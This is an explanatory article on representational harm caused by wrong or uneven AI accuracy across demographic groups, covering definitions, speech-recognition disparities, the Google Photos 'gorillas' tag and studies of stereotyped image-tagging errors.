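# Representational harm from wrong or uneven accuracy across demographic groups

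## Accuracy, error and representation: the basic terms

Representational harm is harm that an AI system does through how it portrays people or fails to recognise them, rather than through what it gives or denies them. The term entered machine learning in 2017, and researchers have since applied it to image tagging, face and speech recognition, search engines and language models. Inaccuracy is one source of this harm, especially when it affects some demographic groups more than others. A system can be right about most people but wrong about one group so often that anyone who relies on it gets a distorted picture of that group, even though the developer's average score looks normal.

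### How an output represents a person

An output represents a person when it amounts to a claim about them, one that could be true or false and that somebody may believe. The claim can take several forms:

- A label. Google Photos at one time tagged pictures of Black people "gorillas", as Gizmodo recounts in *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*.
- A transcript, which attributes words to a speaker. If the software drops one word from "I have not taken the tablets", the patient is on record with the opposite statement.
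- A summary. Software condenses a social worker's notes on an elderly man to a paragraph and leaves out that he can no longer climb stairs. On paper he is now fitter than he is.
- A match. A face recognition system pairs a still from a shop's camera with a photograph in a police file, which amounts to the claim that both show the same person.
- A predicted opinion. A pollster gives a language model a profile, say a 58-year-old Catholic woman in Ohio, and asks how she would vote. Nobody has asked her, and since the profile fits thousands of women, the answer is also a claim about all of them.

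The person an output describes, the person who uses the system and the audience that reads the result may all be different. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes the consumers who use a search engine or recommender system from the providers who supply its items and the subjects those items are about. Sometimes one person fills every role. Someone who dictates a shopping list into a phone and reads it back is the speaker, the user and the whole audience, and can fix a wrong word on the spot. A lecturer with live captions on a screen behind them is worse off, because the audience sees mistakes that the lecturer may not.

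*Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) measured how subtitle errors affect viewers' judgments of a speaker. The researchers took one-minute clips from four talks by South Asian men and used voice-generation software to make two versions of each soundtrack, one in a standard American accent and one in an Indian accent. Viewers saw a clip with either correct subtitles or faulty ones taken from a real captioning service. The 207 viewers rated how clearly the man spoke and how knowledgeable he seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. With correct subtitles, the speakers averaged 3.98 in the Indian accent and 3.88 in the American one; with faulty subtitles, they averaged 3.48 and 3.43. The sound was clear in every version, so viewers rated the speakers lower because of the captioning software's errors.

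Accent made no difference when subtitle quality was the same, contrary to the researchers' prediction. But if subtitle errors cause the penalty, speakers whose accents lead to more errors will be penalized more. This is an inference, because the experiment used the same faulty subtitles for both accents and did not test a captioning service that was less accurate for one of them.

### Ground truth and the rates of error

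The ground truth is the answer against which an evaluator scores an output. For a predicted vote, it may be the vote that the person reports; for the subtitles in the experiment, it was a transcript that one of the researchers typed by hand. People make choices when they create ground truth. For example, an evaluator can compare a machine transcript of stuttered speech with a tidied transcript or with one that keeps every repetition, and the same machine transcript can score well against one and badly against the other. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) describes proposals for using transcripts that keep the repetitions, partly because people who stutter want more say over whether their disfluencies stay in.

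Accuracy is the share of outputs that match the ground truth. Because this measure counts all mistakes alike, evaluators of yes-or-no outputs also count two kinds of mistake separately. A false positive is a "yes" when the true answer is no, and a false negative is a "no" when the true answer is yes. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people for whom the true answer is no. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people for whom the true answer is yes.

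A hypothetical clinic's automated telephone line asks patients "Are you in pain today?" and records a yes or a no. A thousand patients call, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and exactly half of each group say yes. The ground truth is what each patient said.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes, line recorded yes | 432 | 25 | 457 |
| Said yes, line recorded no (false negative) | 18 | 25 | 43 |
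| Said no, line recorded yes (false positive) | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Said no, line recorded no | 432 | 45 | 477 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 70% | 93.4% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 50% | 8.6% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 10% | 4.6% |

The clinic could truthfully advertise that the line is right 93% of the time, but it is right only 70% of the time for group B, and only half the time for group B patients in pain. The gap is not visible in the overall figure because that figure is an average weighted by group size (0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4). Even if the line were wrong about every group B patient, overall accuracy would still be 86.4%. The errors in group B also run mostly in one direction. The records show 30% of the group in pain when the true share is 50%, a signed group error of minus 20 points, whereas in group A the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

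Averages also influence what developers do. One more percentage point of accuracy in group A adds nine correct records, as many as a nine-point gain in group B. So a developer who tunes the line for its overall score has good reason to work on group A. Ekstrand and colleagues warn of this, and also that the average can improve because badly served users leave. Suppose half of the group B patients give up on the line, with the right and wrong records split as before. Overall accuracy rises from 93.4% to 94.6%, although the line is no more accurate for either group. Ekstrand and colleagues cite 2018 simulations by Hashimoto and colleagues in which ordinary training, which minimizes average error, produced this sort of spiral.

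Speech researchers measure errors with the word error rate, because a transcript is not a yes-or-no answer. They count the words that the software replaced, dropped or added, and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the software drops "not" from "I have not taken the tablets", it makes one error in six words, a rate of 0.17. Dropping "the" would give the same rate, even though losing "not" reverses the meaning.

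The best-known figures come from a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran 19.8 hours of speech from five US cities through speech recognition products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched the speakers for age and gender. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes the average word error rates as 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Kadoma and colleagues note that the gap remained even when speakers said identical phrases. These figures describe the products of 2020 and do not measure the accuracy of current ones.

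### Allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm

An error rate measures how often a system is wrong, not how its mistakes affect people. Much of the vocabulary for describing those effects dates from 2017, when Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, wrote a conference paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach called "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning". That December she presented the distinction between allocative and representational harms to a much larger audience in her lecture "The Trouble with Bias" at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

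Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job. Crawford's hypothetical example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms, as Gizmodo quoted the lecture, "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource. Later researchers disagree about what counts as representational harm, but most still distinguish it from allocative harm.

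Earlier work on fairness had looked mainly at allocation. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) calls that a primarily economic view, and recounts Crawford's argument that the biases behind representational harm are also at the root of allocative harm. One of her examples was a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement might hire someone else because of it. Computer vision systems, however, seldom allocate anything, as *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) points out, so a bad image tag harms a group mostly by shaping what viewers believe about it.

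Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others. The term is a slightly later addition, which *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) credits to Bird and colleagues in 2020. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Shelby, Rismani and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found that researchers describe the effects of this harm as extra effort, a degraded or lost benefit, and a feeling of alienation. A participant in one of the reviewed studies said of voice technology that "it doesn't feel inclusive when I have to change how I speak".

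*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, does not treat this kind of harm as separate. It recognises only the two kinds from 2017 and classes high error rates for some speakers as allocative harm, on the ground that poor service burdens those who get it. That choice is defensible, but a separate category is useful because poor service, bad portrayal and unfair allocation can each occur without the others. Someone who has to repeat a request to a voice assistant four times at home has had poor service, but has not lost a job, and no audience has formed a view of them. The man with the faulty subtitles may have been portrayed badly without noticing anything wrong with the service.

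These harms also often occur together. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the literature they reviewed. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* gives the example of a system that works better for speakers of mainstream US English than for speakers of African American Language. Such a system denies speakers of African American Language some of its benefit, and it also denies the legitimacy of how they speak.

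### One bad transcript, three harms

A single error in a US workplace involved all three. The American Civil Liberties Union filed *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) on behalf of a woman it calls D.K., who is Deaf, speaks with a deaf accent and worked for the software company Intuit. In 2020 she was answering customers' tax questions by telephone, while Intuit's software transcribed the calls and scored how closely she followed her scripts. According to the complaint, the software did not recognise all her words, so it recorded her as straying from the script when she had followed it. Her supervisors told her they could do nothing about the measurement. Intuit took her off the telephones and gave her only the customers who wrote in by chat.

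The transcription worked less well for D.K. than for hearing colleagues, which is a quality-of-service harm. The service was uneven because of a pattern of errors, since a single garbled word could happen to anybody. The complaint cites a study in which several speech recognition systems did ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. The score then made her look to her manager like an employee who ignored instructions. This is the representational harm, and it occurred even though D.K. was not a user of the software in any ordinary sense. Intuit used the software, and its output described her to her manager. Finally, she lost the telephone work, which is an allocative harm, though a limited one because she still earned a bonus every year. The complaint adds that the low score may have counted against her in 2024, when Intuit turned her down for promotion after an automated video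 interview and she received advice to "practice active listening".

These are allegations, and both companies reject them. Intuit told the trade publication HR Dive that they are "entirely without merit". HireVue supplied the interview platform, and its chief executive said that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment in that interview. That statement does not cover the earlier episode with the telephone scripts, which involved Intuit's own software.

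D.K. and her manager had worked out that the score was wrong, but it stayed on her record. That is easy to call a harm, but many other wrong outputs are less clear. The first question is therefore when an error is a representational harm and when it is merely an error. The second is how errors about individuals differ from errors about groups, since the clinic's line was right for 70% of group B but still greatly underestimated the share of the group in pain. The third is how to measure disparities between groups. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 published measures of how well AI systems meet ethical principles and found that many had little connection to where people experience the harm.

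## When a wrong output is a representational harm

Researchers agree that tagging Black people in a photograph as gorillas was a representational harm, but they disagree about why. Some hold that the tag did harm because it lowered the standing of Black people as a group, while others think it was enough that the tag described the people in the photograph incorrectly. Both explanations fit this case, but they lead to different conclusions about a transcript that garbles one man's words or a caption that is accurate but insulting.

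### The narrow and wide definitions

The narrow definition comes from *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, by Jared Katzman, Angelina Wang and colleagues, including Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach, who helped introduce the term "representational harm" in 2017. By their definition, an image tagging system causes representational harm when it contributes to "the reproduction of harmful social hierarchies", that is, when it casts some social groups as inferior and helps keep them subordinate. They stress that representational harms "are not harms to specific individuals". The harm is to a group's standing, so it affects every member, including people whose pictures the system has never processed.

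Katzman and colleagues do recognise that a tag can harm one person. A system that infers gender from appearance imposes an identity on people, usually without asking them, which may deprive them of some autonomy. They call this denying people the ability to self-identify, and they class it as an individual harm, separate from representational harm. A pattern of such denials can also harm a group. If the only tags are "man" and "woman", the system mislabels every non-binary person and so erases non-binary people as a group. It may also expose them to surveillance, violence or the loss of a job.

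Ekstrand and colleagues, writing about search engines and recommender systems, define representational harm much more broadly. They say it arises when a system "represents groups or individuals incorrectly", either internally or in what it shows to others, even if no group loses standing. One of their examples is a book catalogue that gives an author the wrong gender.

The definitions differ on who can be harmed and whether the output has to be wrong. Read literally, the wide definition counts a representation as harmful if and only if it is incorrect. The narrow definition allows for false tags that do no representational harm and true tags that do a lot. Ekstrand and colleagues do not hold strictly to the literal reading, since they also warn about results that describe people accurately but unnecessarily, in a way that plays on a stereotype the user already holds.

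Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, go further than Ekstrand and colleagues in focusing on individuals. They study misrepresentation of a person regardless of whether that person belongs to a protected group. Suppose a bank asks loan applicants how long they have been in their current job. The answer may predict repayment well for most people, but a reliable borrower who changed jobs last month would give a true answer that is misleading because of the bank's choice of question. Elstner and Potthast propose checking the profile behind a decision against a description that the applicant writes. They built a test set of 30,000 such descriptions by generating them from German credit records of the 1970s, so it can show how the check would work, but not how often real profiles fail it.

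### Changed minds and speech acts

Neither definition specifies what has to happen in anyone's mind for harm to occur. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) surveyed existing definitions and found that all but one, denial of self-identification, relied on observable behaviour such as derogatory language, discrimination or violence. Chien and Danks regard behaviour as a symptom, and want the definition to include changes in how people think and feel, such as their beliefs, attention or emotions, that may harm an individual. If a girl stops considering engineering because of the pictures a system has shown her, she may have suffered a representational harm even if nobody has treated her badly.

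Chien and Danks also explain that a system can harm a group without significantly harming any individual in it, and vice versa. If a system makes each woman in a large population slightly less likely to apply for a job, the effect on any one woman may be too small to matter, while the effect on the workforce is large. An output may also badly discourage one person without changing the figures for her group, and she is still harmed. To detect such changes, they suggest established psychological questionnaires, such as the Social Phobia Inventory, though they concede that a survey after every interaction would annoy users and bias the answers.

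The weakness of this account is that it makes the harm depend on how the person reacts. It would count a man who laughs off a slur as unharmed, but might count a fair and courteous credit decision as harmful if the applicant broods over it. The problem is smaller if bystanders' beliefs also count, because the slur may change what they think of its target.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what an output does from what happens because of it. J. L. Austin's speech act theory separates the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs with them, and the effects on the world. In "Can you pass the salt?", the words form a question, the act is a request, and the effect may be that somebody passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, and the entrenchment of harmful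 social hierarchies as the harm that results from them. A social hierarchy is an ordering of people or groups that gives some of them more power, status or resources than others.

They define each act by the comparison it draws:

- A stereotyping output presents the members of a group as similar to each other and different from outsiders, and treats some trait as the mark of a genuine member. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine".
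- A demeaning output also sets a group apart, in a way that disempowers it, but does not make any trait a test of membership.
- An erasing output plays down differences that matter, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

On this scheme, Chien and Danks list effects, and Katzman and colleagues mostly list acts. The two lists are compatible, but Corvi and colleagues disagree with Katzman and colleagues about self-identification. They argue that denying people self-identification is a direct consequence of assigning them to a group, which need not involve a stereotype, and that this denial does not cause stereotyping or erasure. They also separate out what they call harms of individual characterization, such as insults that reinforce a pecking order within one family or workplace.

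Their scheme fits uneven accuracy less well. It applies to single utterances, and they note that they did not take a performance-based approach. A speech recogniser that makes twice as many mistakes with Black speakers may never produce a single transcript that counts as demeaning or erasing, because the disparity exists only in the error rates. They also say that an output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system generates it. That would include outputs nobody reads, which is hard to reconcile with their view that an output gets its meaning from the person who interprets it.

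### Which types of harm need an error

Katzman and colleagues divide representational harm into four types: reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing social groups. Kong (2025) argues in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* that any one of them is enough to establish representational harm. How much accuracy matters depends on whether a system has to be wrong to cause these harms.

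Reifying a group means treating it as natural and fixed when its boundaries are contested and changing. Software that sorts faces into male and female reifies gender whichever answer it gives, because its design assumes that there are only two genders and that appearance reveals them. Better accuracy does not fix this, and Katzman and colleagues list even a system that appears to apply gender tags perfectly as an example of reification. Kong describes airport body scanners that require an officer to select "male" or "female". A non-binary traveller often sets off an alert whichever the officer picks, so the officer has no correct choice.

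Stereotyping often involves mistakes. Researchers have found image taggers that labelled female doctors as nurses and female snowboarders as men. A tagger may make such mistakes because it associates an activity with a group, and so labels anyone on a snowboard as a man, or because it associates a group's typical appearance with something else, such as long hair with nursing. But some systems also tend to tag men with professions and women with features of their appearance. Even if all of those tags are correct, the selection suggests that men matter for their work and women for their looks.

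Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect. Some demeaning outputs are errors, such as the gorilla tag and the label "chain mail" for the wedding clothes of South Asian bridegrooms, which Kong cites from a 2017 study. Other demeaning outputs cannot be right or wrong. There is no ground truth for "beautiful", but a tagger that applies the word less often to one group ranks that group lower. A story cannot be wrong about invented characters either, but when Kong's team asked language models from large South Korean technology companies for stories about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit.

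Erasure, the failure to recognise a group, its members or things tied to its identity, comes closest to requiring an error. An image tagger produces a false negative when it does not recognise a woman in a hijab as a person, or when it fails to tag a menorah, perhaps because its developers never put the word on its list. Katzman and colleagues also give the example of a picture of marching suffragists that a system tags "people", "walking" and "street". These tags are all true, but they leave out the reason for the march.

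An output cannot mention everything, so not every omission is erasure. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* proposes comparing the output with an alternative that does less to reproduce an unjust pattern, which the evaluator has to specify. The output erases something if it de-emphasizes it relative to that alternative. The comparison covers only information that the output ought to reflect. For example, a summary can erase people's nationalities only if the original documents mentioned them. An output must therefore fall short in some way to count as erasure, but it need not contain a false statement.

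A system's output could therefore match the ground truth perfectly and still cause all four types of harm. For example, a description of the suffragist picture that leaves out the protest would count as correct if the people who wrote the ground truth had left it out too.

### From a false output to a harm

Although harm does not always require an error, many errors do harm. The argument that a particular error is a representational harm has four premises:

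1. The output amounts to a claim about a person.
2. The claim is false.
3. The claim reaches somebody, or shapes how somebody treats the person.
4. The claim bears on the person's standing or on how they understand themselves.

To conclude that the system has harmed a person by how it portrayed them, we need a definition of harm. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an article about the harms of forecasting, provisionally defines harm as wrongly or unjustly setting back an interest of an individual or a collective. People have an interest in how others see them, and a false claim about them can set that interest back. The definition doesn't specify what makes a setback wrongful, and much of the disagreement is about this.

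Corvi and colleagues accept that software producing a probable string of words has no intent, but they argue that readers still interpret its output by the ordinary conventions of language. A manager who reads an incorrect statement that an employee skipped the script is misinformed about the employee, even though the software intended nothing. The objection that software makes no claims because it lacks intent has more force for outputs that nobody reads as descriptions. Katzman and colleagues contrast image tags, which are often for human readers, with the object labels inside a partly self-driving car, where a mistake may kill a pedestrian without portraying the pedestrian to anyone.

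It can be hard to establish that a claim is false. If a lender's software gives a borrower a 30% risk of default and the borrower repays, the score was not necessarily wrong, since most people with that score repay. Claims about cultures and groups may have no settled truth to check them against. Engelmann and Susser (2026) point out in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that members disagree about what defines their group, that its boundaries shift, and that somebody has to decide whose account is authoritative. Even averaging the views of a panel drawn from the group may produce a description that few members recognise.

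These difficulties are serious for a claim about what a traditional wedding looks like. They matter much less for a claim about whether a patient said "not" or whether a particular woman voted, because there is a ground truth and the person concerned often knows it.

Engelmann and Susser also object that truth is the wrong standard. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. These results roughly matched the US workforce at the time, but arguably still reinforced an association between women and lower-status work. Beeghly (2021), in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, rejects what she calls the falsity hypothesis, the common assumption that stereotypes are by nature false or inaccurate. If she is right, correcting errors will not remove every harmful stereotype. But this does not refute the argument from error,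 which describes one way an output can do harm and allows for others.

Some philosophers would drop the requirement that the claim reach anybody. They hold that people can wrong each other simply by what they believe, as when a teacher privately assumes that a girl cannot do mathematics and never lets it show. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) raises the possibility that beliefs formed by artificial agents could wrong people in the same way. Its example is Brisha Borden, a defendant whom the COMPAS software scored for risk of reoffending. The paper leaves open whether the software itself can wrong her.

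The philosopher Clinton Castro argues that people can be wronged even before a mistake happens. On his account, as reported in *People are not coins* (Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues, 2022), exposing people to a risk of misclassification that they could reasonably reject fails to respect their individuality. On that view, an employer could wrong a deaf employee by choosing unsuitable transcription software, even if the software happened to get every word right.

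These may well be wrongs, but not every wrong is a harm. An employee whom the software transcribes correctly by luck was still put at risk, but it would be odd to say that the software portrayed her badly. So there is good reason to keep the third premise for harm, while accepting that an employer can be at fault before anyone is harmed.

The premise about standing is the most contested. Kong thinks that fairness in machine learning is mainly about structural inequality, and sets aside statistical mistakes unrelated to it. If an insurer's model wrongly predicts that drivers of red cars have more costly accidents, Kong sees an economic problem but not a core moral one. Kong draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that the point of equality is for people to relate to one another as equals. Anderson describes three kinds of hierarchy that prevent this: public stereotypes stigmatise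 a group, institutions give its interests less weight, or its members are subject to other people's arbitrary authority.

Engelmann and Susser reach a similar conclusion by drawing on Nancy Fraser, a political theorist who holds that justice requires arrangements under which all adults can interact as peers. One of Fraser's examples is a Black banker on Wall Street who has plenty of money but has trouble getting a taxi. A theory of justice based only on the distribution of resources would not account for this injustice. Engelmann and Susser conclude that inaccuracy is a useful warning sign, but is unjust only where it contributes to unequal standing.

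That is a plausible test for injustice between groups, but it is too strict as a test for harm. If a faulty headset, rather than an accent, had caused the software to record an employee as ignoring her scripts, her manager would still think less of her for no good reason. She would have lost standing at work, and it would be strange to deny that the record harmed her just because no social group was involved. Harm to a group still differs in an important way, because correcting one deaf employee's record does nothing for the next deaf employee, whereas correcting her record would largely repair the damage to her. Harm in a single case can also be harder to prove. Experiments like the one with faulty subtitles can show that a kind of error lowers people's opinion of a speaker, but they cannot show what a particular manager thought.

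### Five hard cases

The definitions give different answers when some of these premises fail. The researchers discuss only some of these cases, so most of the answers below are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Narrow definition | Wide definition | Harm as changed thoughts and feelings | Harm as entrenched hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False but trivial tag | No | Yes, read literally | Only if it affects someone | No |
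| True but demeaning description | Yes | No, read literally | If it affects someone | Yes |
| User profile that nobody reads | Only through what it leads to | Yes, read literally | Only through what it leads to | Only through what it leads to |
| Low credit score, loan granted | No, for one applicant | Yes, if the score is wrong | If the applicant thinks less of themselves | Not without a link to a hierarchy |
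| Single misgendering | No, but an individual harm | Yes | If it affects someone | If it demeans or erases |
| Systematic misgendering | Yes | Yes | If it affects people | Yes |

Suppose a photo application tags a man's raincoat as a dressing gown. The tag is false and describes him, but nobody will think less of him for it. Counting every such error would make the serious cases hard to pick out, so the wide definition must at least require that the error set back some interest. That interest may belong to someone other than the person in the picture. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a search page that showed photographs under the heading "Famous Cherokee Indians", although most of the celebrities had no documented Cherokee ancestry. The mistake probably did the celebrities little harm, but it mattered more to the Cherokee nation because it gave users a false idea of what being Cherokee means.

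True descriptions are harder to judge, because some unflattering ones are useful. Chien and Danks give the example of a model that portrays less-educated people as less creditworthy. They think this may be permissible as a description of the current economy, and that it could help policymakers widen access to finance. Removing the association might lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers need. A lender has much more reason to use that information than a stranger browsing photographs has to see a caption about someone's weight. Katzman and colleagues also think the right choice depends on the use. Developers of a social media platform might remove tags that could demean a group, while developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than sometimes misidentifying them.

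A recommender system typically stores each user as an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns from what the user has watched, read or bought. The list may encode a stereotype even though no human reads it. For example, someone who watches a few action films may then receive "guy" movies instead of suggestions that reflect the rest of their taste. Ekstrand and colleagues include internal representations in their general definition, but for recommenders they distinguish an unfair embedding from the harms it may cause. Such an embedding can lead to bad portrayals or an unfair distribution of benefits, or another part of the system may compensate for it.

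The second position is more convincing. A stereotyped profile that changed nothing would be defective but harm no one. In practice, most profiles do have effects, because their purpose is to choose what to show the user, and the user may well notice what kind of person the recommendations seem to be for. Knowing that a system is tracking and profiling them can also affect users, and Ekstrand and colleagues point out that marginalised users may find this knowledge considerably more threatening.

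*Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (Ekstrand and Pera, 2022) recommends a technical remedy that Beutel and colleagues proposed in 2017. A second model is trained to predict a user's gender or race from the embedding, and the developers train the recommender to make those predictions fail. This can make recommendations less stereotyped, but it does not guarantee a more accurate profile. If gender predicts part of what some users like, the remedy may discard correct information about them. Under a literal reading of the wide definition, that could replace one misrepresentation with another.

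In Chien and Danks's credit case, software marks an applicant as a credit risk, but the bank lends the money anyway. The applicant has the loan, so there is no allocative harm, but there may be a representational one, particularly if the label wrongly leads the applicant to think badly of themselves. That effect depends on the applicant finding out about the label. If only a clerk sees it, the harm would have to lie in the clerk's opinion of the applicant, and if nobody sees it, there is little harm until another lender uses the score. Repaying the loan would not prove the score wrong, so an applicant who wanted to contest it would do better to challenge the information behind it, as Elstner and Potthast propose.

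The narrow and wide definitions differ most clearly on misgendering. If a system calls one woman "he" because of a typing mistake in her record, Katzman and colleagues would class this as an individual harm, and Ekstrand and colleagues as a representational one. The disagreement is partly about words, since both recognise that she was harmed, but it matters more when an organisation decides what to measure. Her complaint might never be recorded if an evaluator looks only for harm to groups. An evaluator who only counts individual complaints might miss that most come from transgender people.

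No definition states how many cases make a pattern, and a count is not always necessary. Ekstrand and colleagues cite the Virtual International Authority File, a library database of authors that, as of 2020, did not accurately store multiple or non-binary gender identities. Because of this design, any book recommender that relied on the database would routinely misdescribe non-binary authors, so the error would be systematic even if only one author had found it.

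## Why the same error rate can harm one group more

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software engineer, found a folder labelled "gorillas" in Google Photos, a new service that sorted pictures by what they showed. The folder held more than 80 photographs he had taken of a Black friend at a concert, according to The New York Times article *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* The software had sorted other pictures correctly, including those of the graduation of Alciné's brother, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015).

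Google apologised, and one of its senior engineers, Yonatan Zunger, replied publicly to Alciné. Zunger said the software used to tag people of all races as dogs, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Technically, the two mistakes are much the same, since in both cases the software takes a person for an animal. But people have long dehumanised Black people by comparing them to gorillas, which is why *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* classes the tag on this photograph as demeaning.

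Suppose a tagger mistakes one person in 10,000 for an animal, whatever their race, but tags the white people as dogs and the Black people as gorillas. An auditor who compared error rates would find no disparity, even though the mistakes do far more harm to Black people. The same is true of mistakes about objects. In 2020, Google's software labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. If the label had been "pen", the error would have counted the same in an accuracy score, but few people would have minded.

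To fix the problem, Google stopped using the label. More than two years later, Google Photos still could not find gorillas, according to Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The New York Times tested Google Photos and Apple Photos in 2023, and neither could find gorillas. Apple Photos returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, for example on a roll of Gorilla Tape, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

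In effect, Google was weighting errors by the harm they do. The software now misses every gorilla, which makes little sense as a way to reduce errors. It makes sense only if tagging one Black person as a gorilla is worse than missing any number of real ones. The harm was easy to judge in this case, but it is much less obvious how bad it is to tag an oven in a picture of a woman who is nowhere near one.

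### Which mistakes people see as stereotypes

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, ran four studies of errors like the imaginary oven. They looked at false positives in photo search, where a user types "oven" and gets a picture that doesn't contain one. They distinguish three types of error:

- A stereotype-reinforcing error matches a common belief about the person's group, such as a false "oven" on a picture of a woman.
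- A stereotype-violating error goes against such a belief, such as a false "oven" on a picture of a man.
- A neutral error involves an object with no such association, such as a false "bowl" on a picture of a woman.

Researchers asked 80 Americans, half women and half men, which of the 80 everyday objects in COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, carry a stereotype. More than half marked 13 objects as stereotypes, including handbags and wine glasses for women and ties and trucks for men. Nobody marked any of 18 other objects, including carrots, traffic lights and keyboards. Earlier researchers had used false "keyboard" tags on pictures of men as an example of stereotyping.

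The researchers then asked 120 new participants about the 600 objects in a larger collection, OpenImages. A majority marked 249 of them as gender-stereotyped, a much higher proportion than in the first survey. *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors*, an earlier draft by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023), suggests that people marked fewer objects in the first survey because they had to answer follow-up questions about each one they marked. The larger survey also had only about ten people judging each object, so six could make a majority. The exact counts are therefore not very reliable, but in both surveys most objects carried no gender stereotype.

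The second study analysed the written explanations from the COCO survey. The most common reason for calling something a stereotype, given in 45% of explanations, was that people often see the group with the object ("women are often seen wearing handbags"). Another 22% mentioned a job or social role, such as women doing the cooking, and 11% mentioned a character trait. People also gave different reasons for the same association. For cats and women, they mentioned the "cat lady", women being fonder of cats than of dogs, and the slang word "cougar".

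Respondents also disagreed about harm. Among the stereotypes about women, they called the one about ovens harmful most often and the one about hair dryers least often. Leaving aside answers that only repeated that something was a stereotype, 40% of the explanations of harm were about exclusion, for example that people look down on a man who cooks dinner. Another 26% were about pressure to conform, such as the expectation that women must make the dinner. When respondents said which gender was harmed, women named women 79% of the time and men did so 67% of the time, but the margins of error overlap.

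Software would cost less than asking people which errors are stereotypical, but one common automated measure, bias amplification, often disagrees with people's judgments. It measures whether a model strengthens associations between gender and objects that already exist in its training data. An influential version from 2017 found that ovens, wine glasses and potted plants in COCO were skewed towards men, whereas Wang and colleagues' participants associated all three with women. A developer who used that measure to correct the model might cause it to report ovens that aren't there in pictures of women. On OpenImages, the same measure identified only half of the objects that people had marked as stereotypes, and for those 249 objects it picked the right gender 57% of the time, not much better than chance.

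Newer language models may do better, but Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) found systematic blind spots in how language models judge harm. They had 247 people rate how harmful various stereotyped associations were.

### Changed beliefs and reported distress

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm an error can do. It does pragmatic harm when it worsens somebody's beliefs about a group, or their attitudes or behaviour towards it. Experiential harm is the distress people report, such as feeling upset or ashamed. Either can occur without the other, since a tag can hurt a woman without changing anybody's opinion of women, or lower a man's opinion of women without any woman knowing about it.

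Wang and colleagues tested for pragmatic harm by randomly assigning 600 people to see one of the three types of error. Participants imagined that they were looking for a particular picture in a page of search results on their own phone. The page described in the 2023 draft had eight photographs, of which five contained the object and three were mistakes that a real vision model had made. To compare a reinforcing error with a neutral one, the researchers kept the same photographs and changed only the search word, from "oven" to "bowl". Every photograph with an oven also had a bowl, so nothing else about the page could explain a difference. A second set of pages used hair dryers and toothbrushes.

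Afterwards, participants estimated whether men or women use the objects more and who tends to be the homemaker. They rated women's warmth and competence, said how much they felt emotions such as respect, pity and envy towards women, and answered questions about benevolent sexism, the view that women need men's protection. To measure behaviour, the researchers had them tag and caption pictures, because online workers like these often produce the labels that train vision models.

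Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences after adjusting for the number of comparisons, contrary to their hypothesis. Participants held stereotyped beliefs, but the type of error they saw did not measurably change those beliefs. With about 200 people per condition, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but would usually have missed one of 0.1.

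Other experiments suggest that any effect is likely to be small, at least for familiar stereotypes. Kay and colleagues found in 2015 that the gender balance of image search results accounted for about 7% of a person's opinion of the gender balance in an occupation. Vlasceanu and Amodio did find an effect on beliefs, but for occupations that people have few preconceptions about, such as peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter). A few mislabelled photographs may do little to strengthen a stereotype that people have heard all their lives, such as that women belong in the kitchen.

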